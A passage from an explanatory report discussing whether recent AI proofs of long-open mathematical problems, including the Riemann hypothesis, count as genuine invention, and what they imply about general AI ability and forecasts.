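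Famous open problems are unusually good tests because people named them long before language models existed, nobody can change what counts as a solution, and no model could have read the answer in its training data. Forecasts can still get the date wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60 per cent forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025. None did, but the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved within a year of the deadline.

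These proofs can be considered inventions because their arguments were new and settled questions that experts had failed to settle for decades or longer. They were both new and good, in Burnell and colleagues' terms.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize takes the narrower view that AI has shown it can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalized them. On this view, people did part of the inventing by finding the question and stating it precisely. The computer could then try many approaches and reject those that failed.

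If that objection means the proofs were not inventive at all, it would also rule out Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles did not think of the theorem, which was over 350 years old when he proved it, but few people would deny that his proof was inventive. Checking only eliminates bad arguments, and there are far too many possible arguments to find a good one by trying them blindly. The objection works better against the claim that AI can do every kind of invention, because some inventions, such as Darwin's theory of natural selection, don't start with a precise statement to prove.

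Companies announce their successes but rarely say how many problems they tried, so it is hard to estimate how often AI solves a problem of this kind. But luck with one problem is a poor explanation for these successes, since Willison (2026) noted a September release titled "Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science".

The proofs are weaker evidence of general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture when it was still doing badly on ARC-AGI-3's games. A person who could solve the conjecture would almost certainly do better at the games. Part of the gap came from the harness, but mathematics is also an exceptionally clean task, with a definite goal and a reliable check. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

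The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely important enough for Brundage's bet, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The task also requires the discovery to be "paradigm-shifting" and to involve little or no human help. The first requirement depends on whether the proof's methods change how mathematicians work, which may not be clear by the end of 2027, and the second depends on how much of the proof came from Alpöge.
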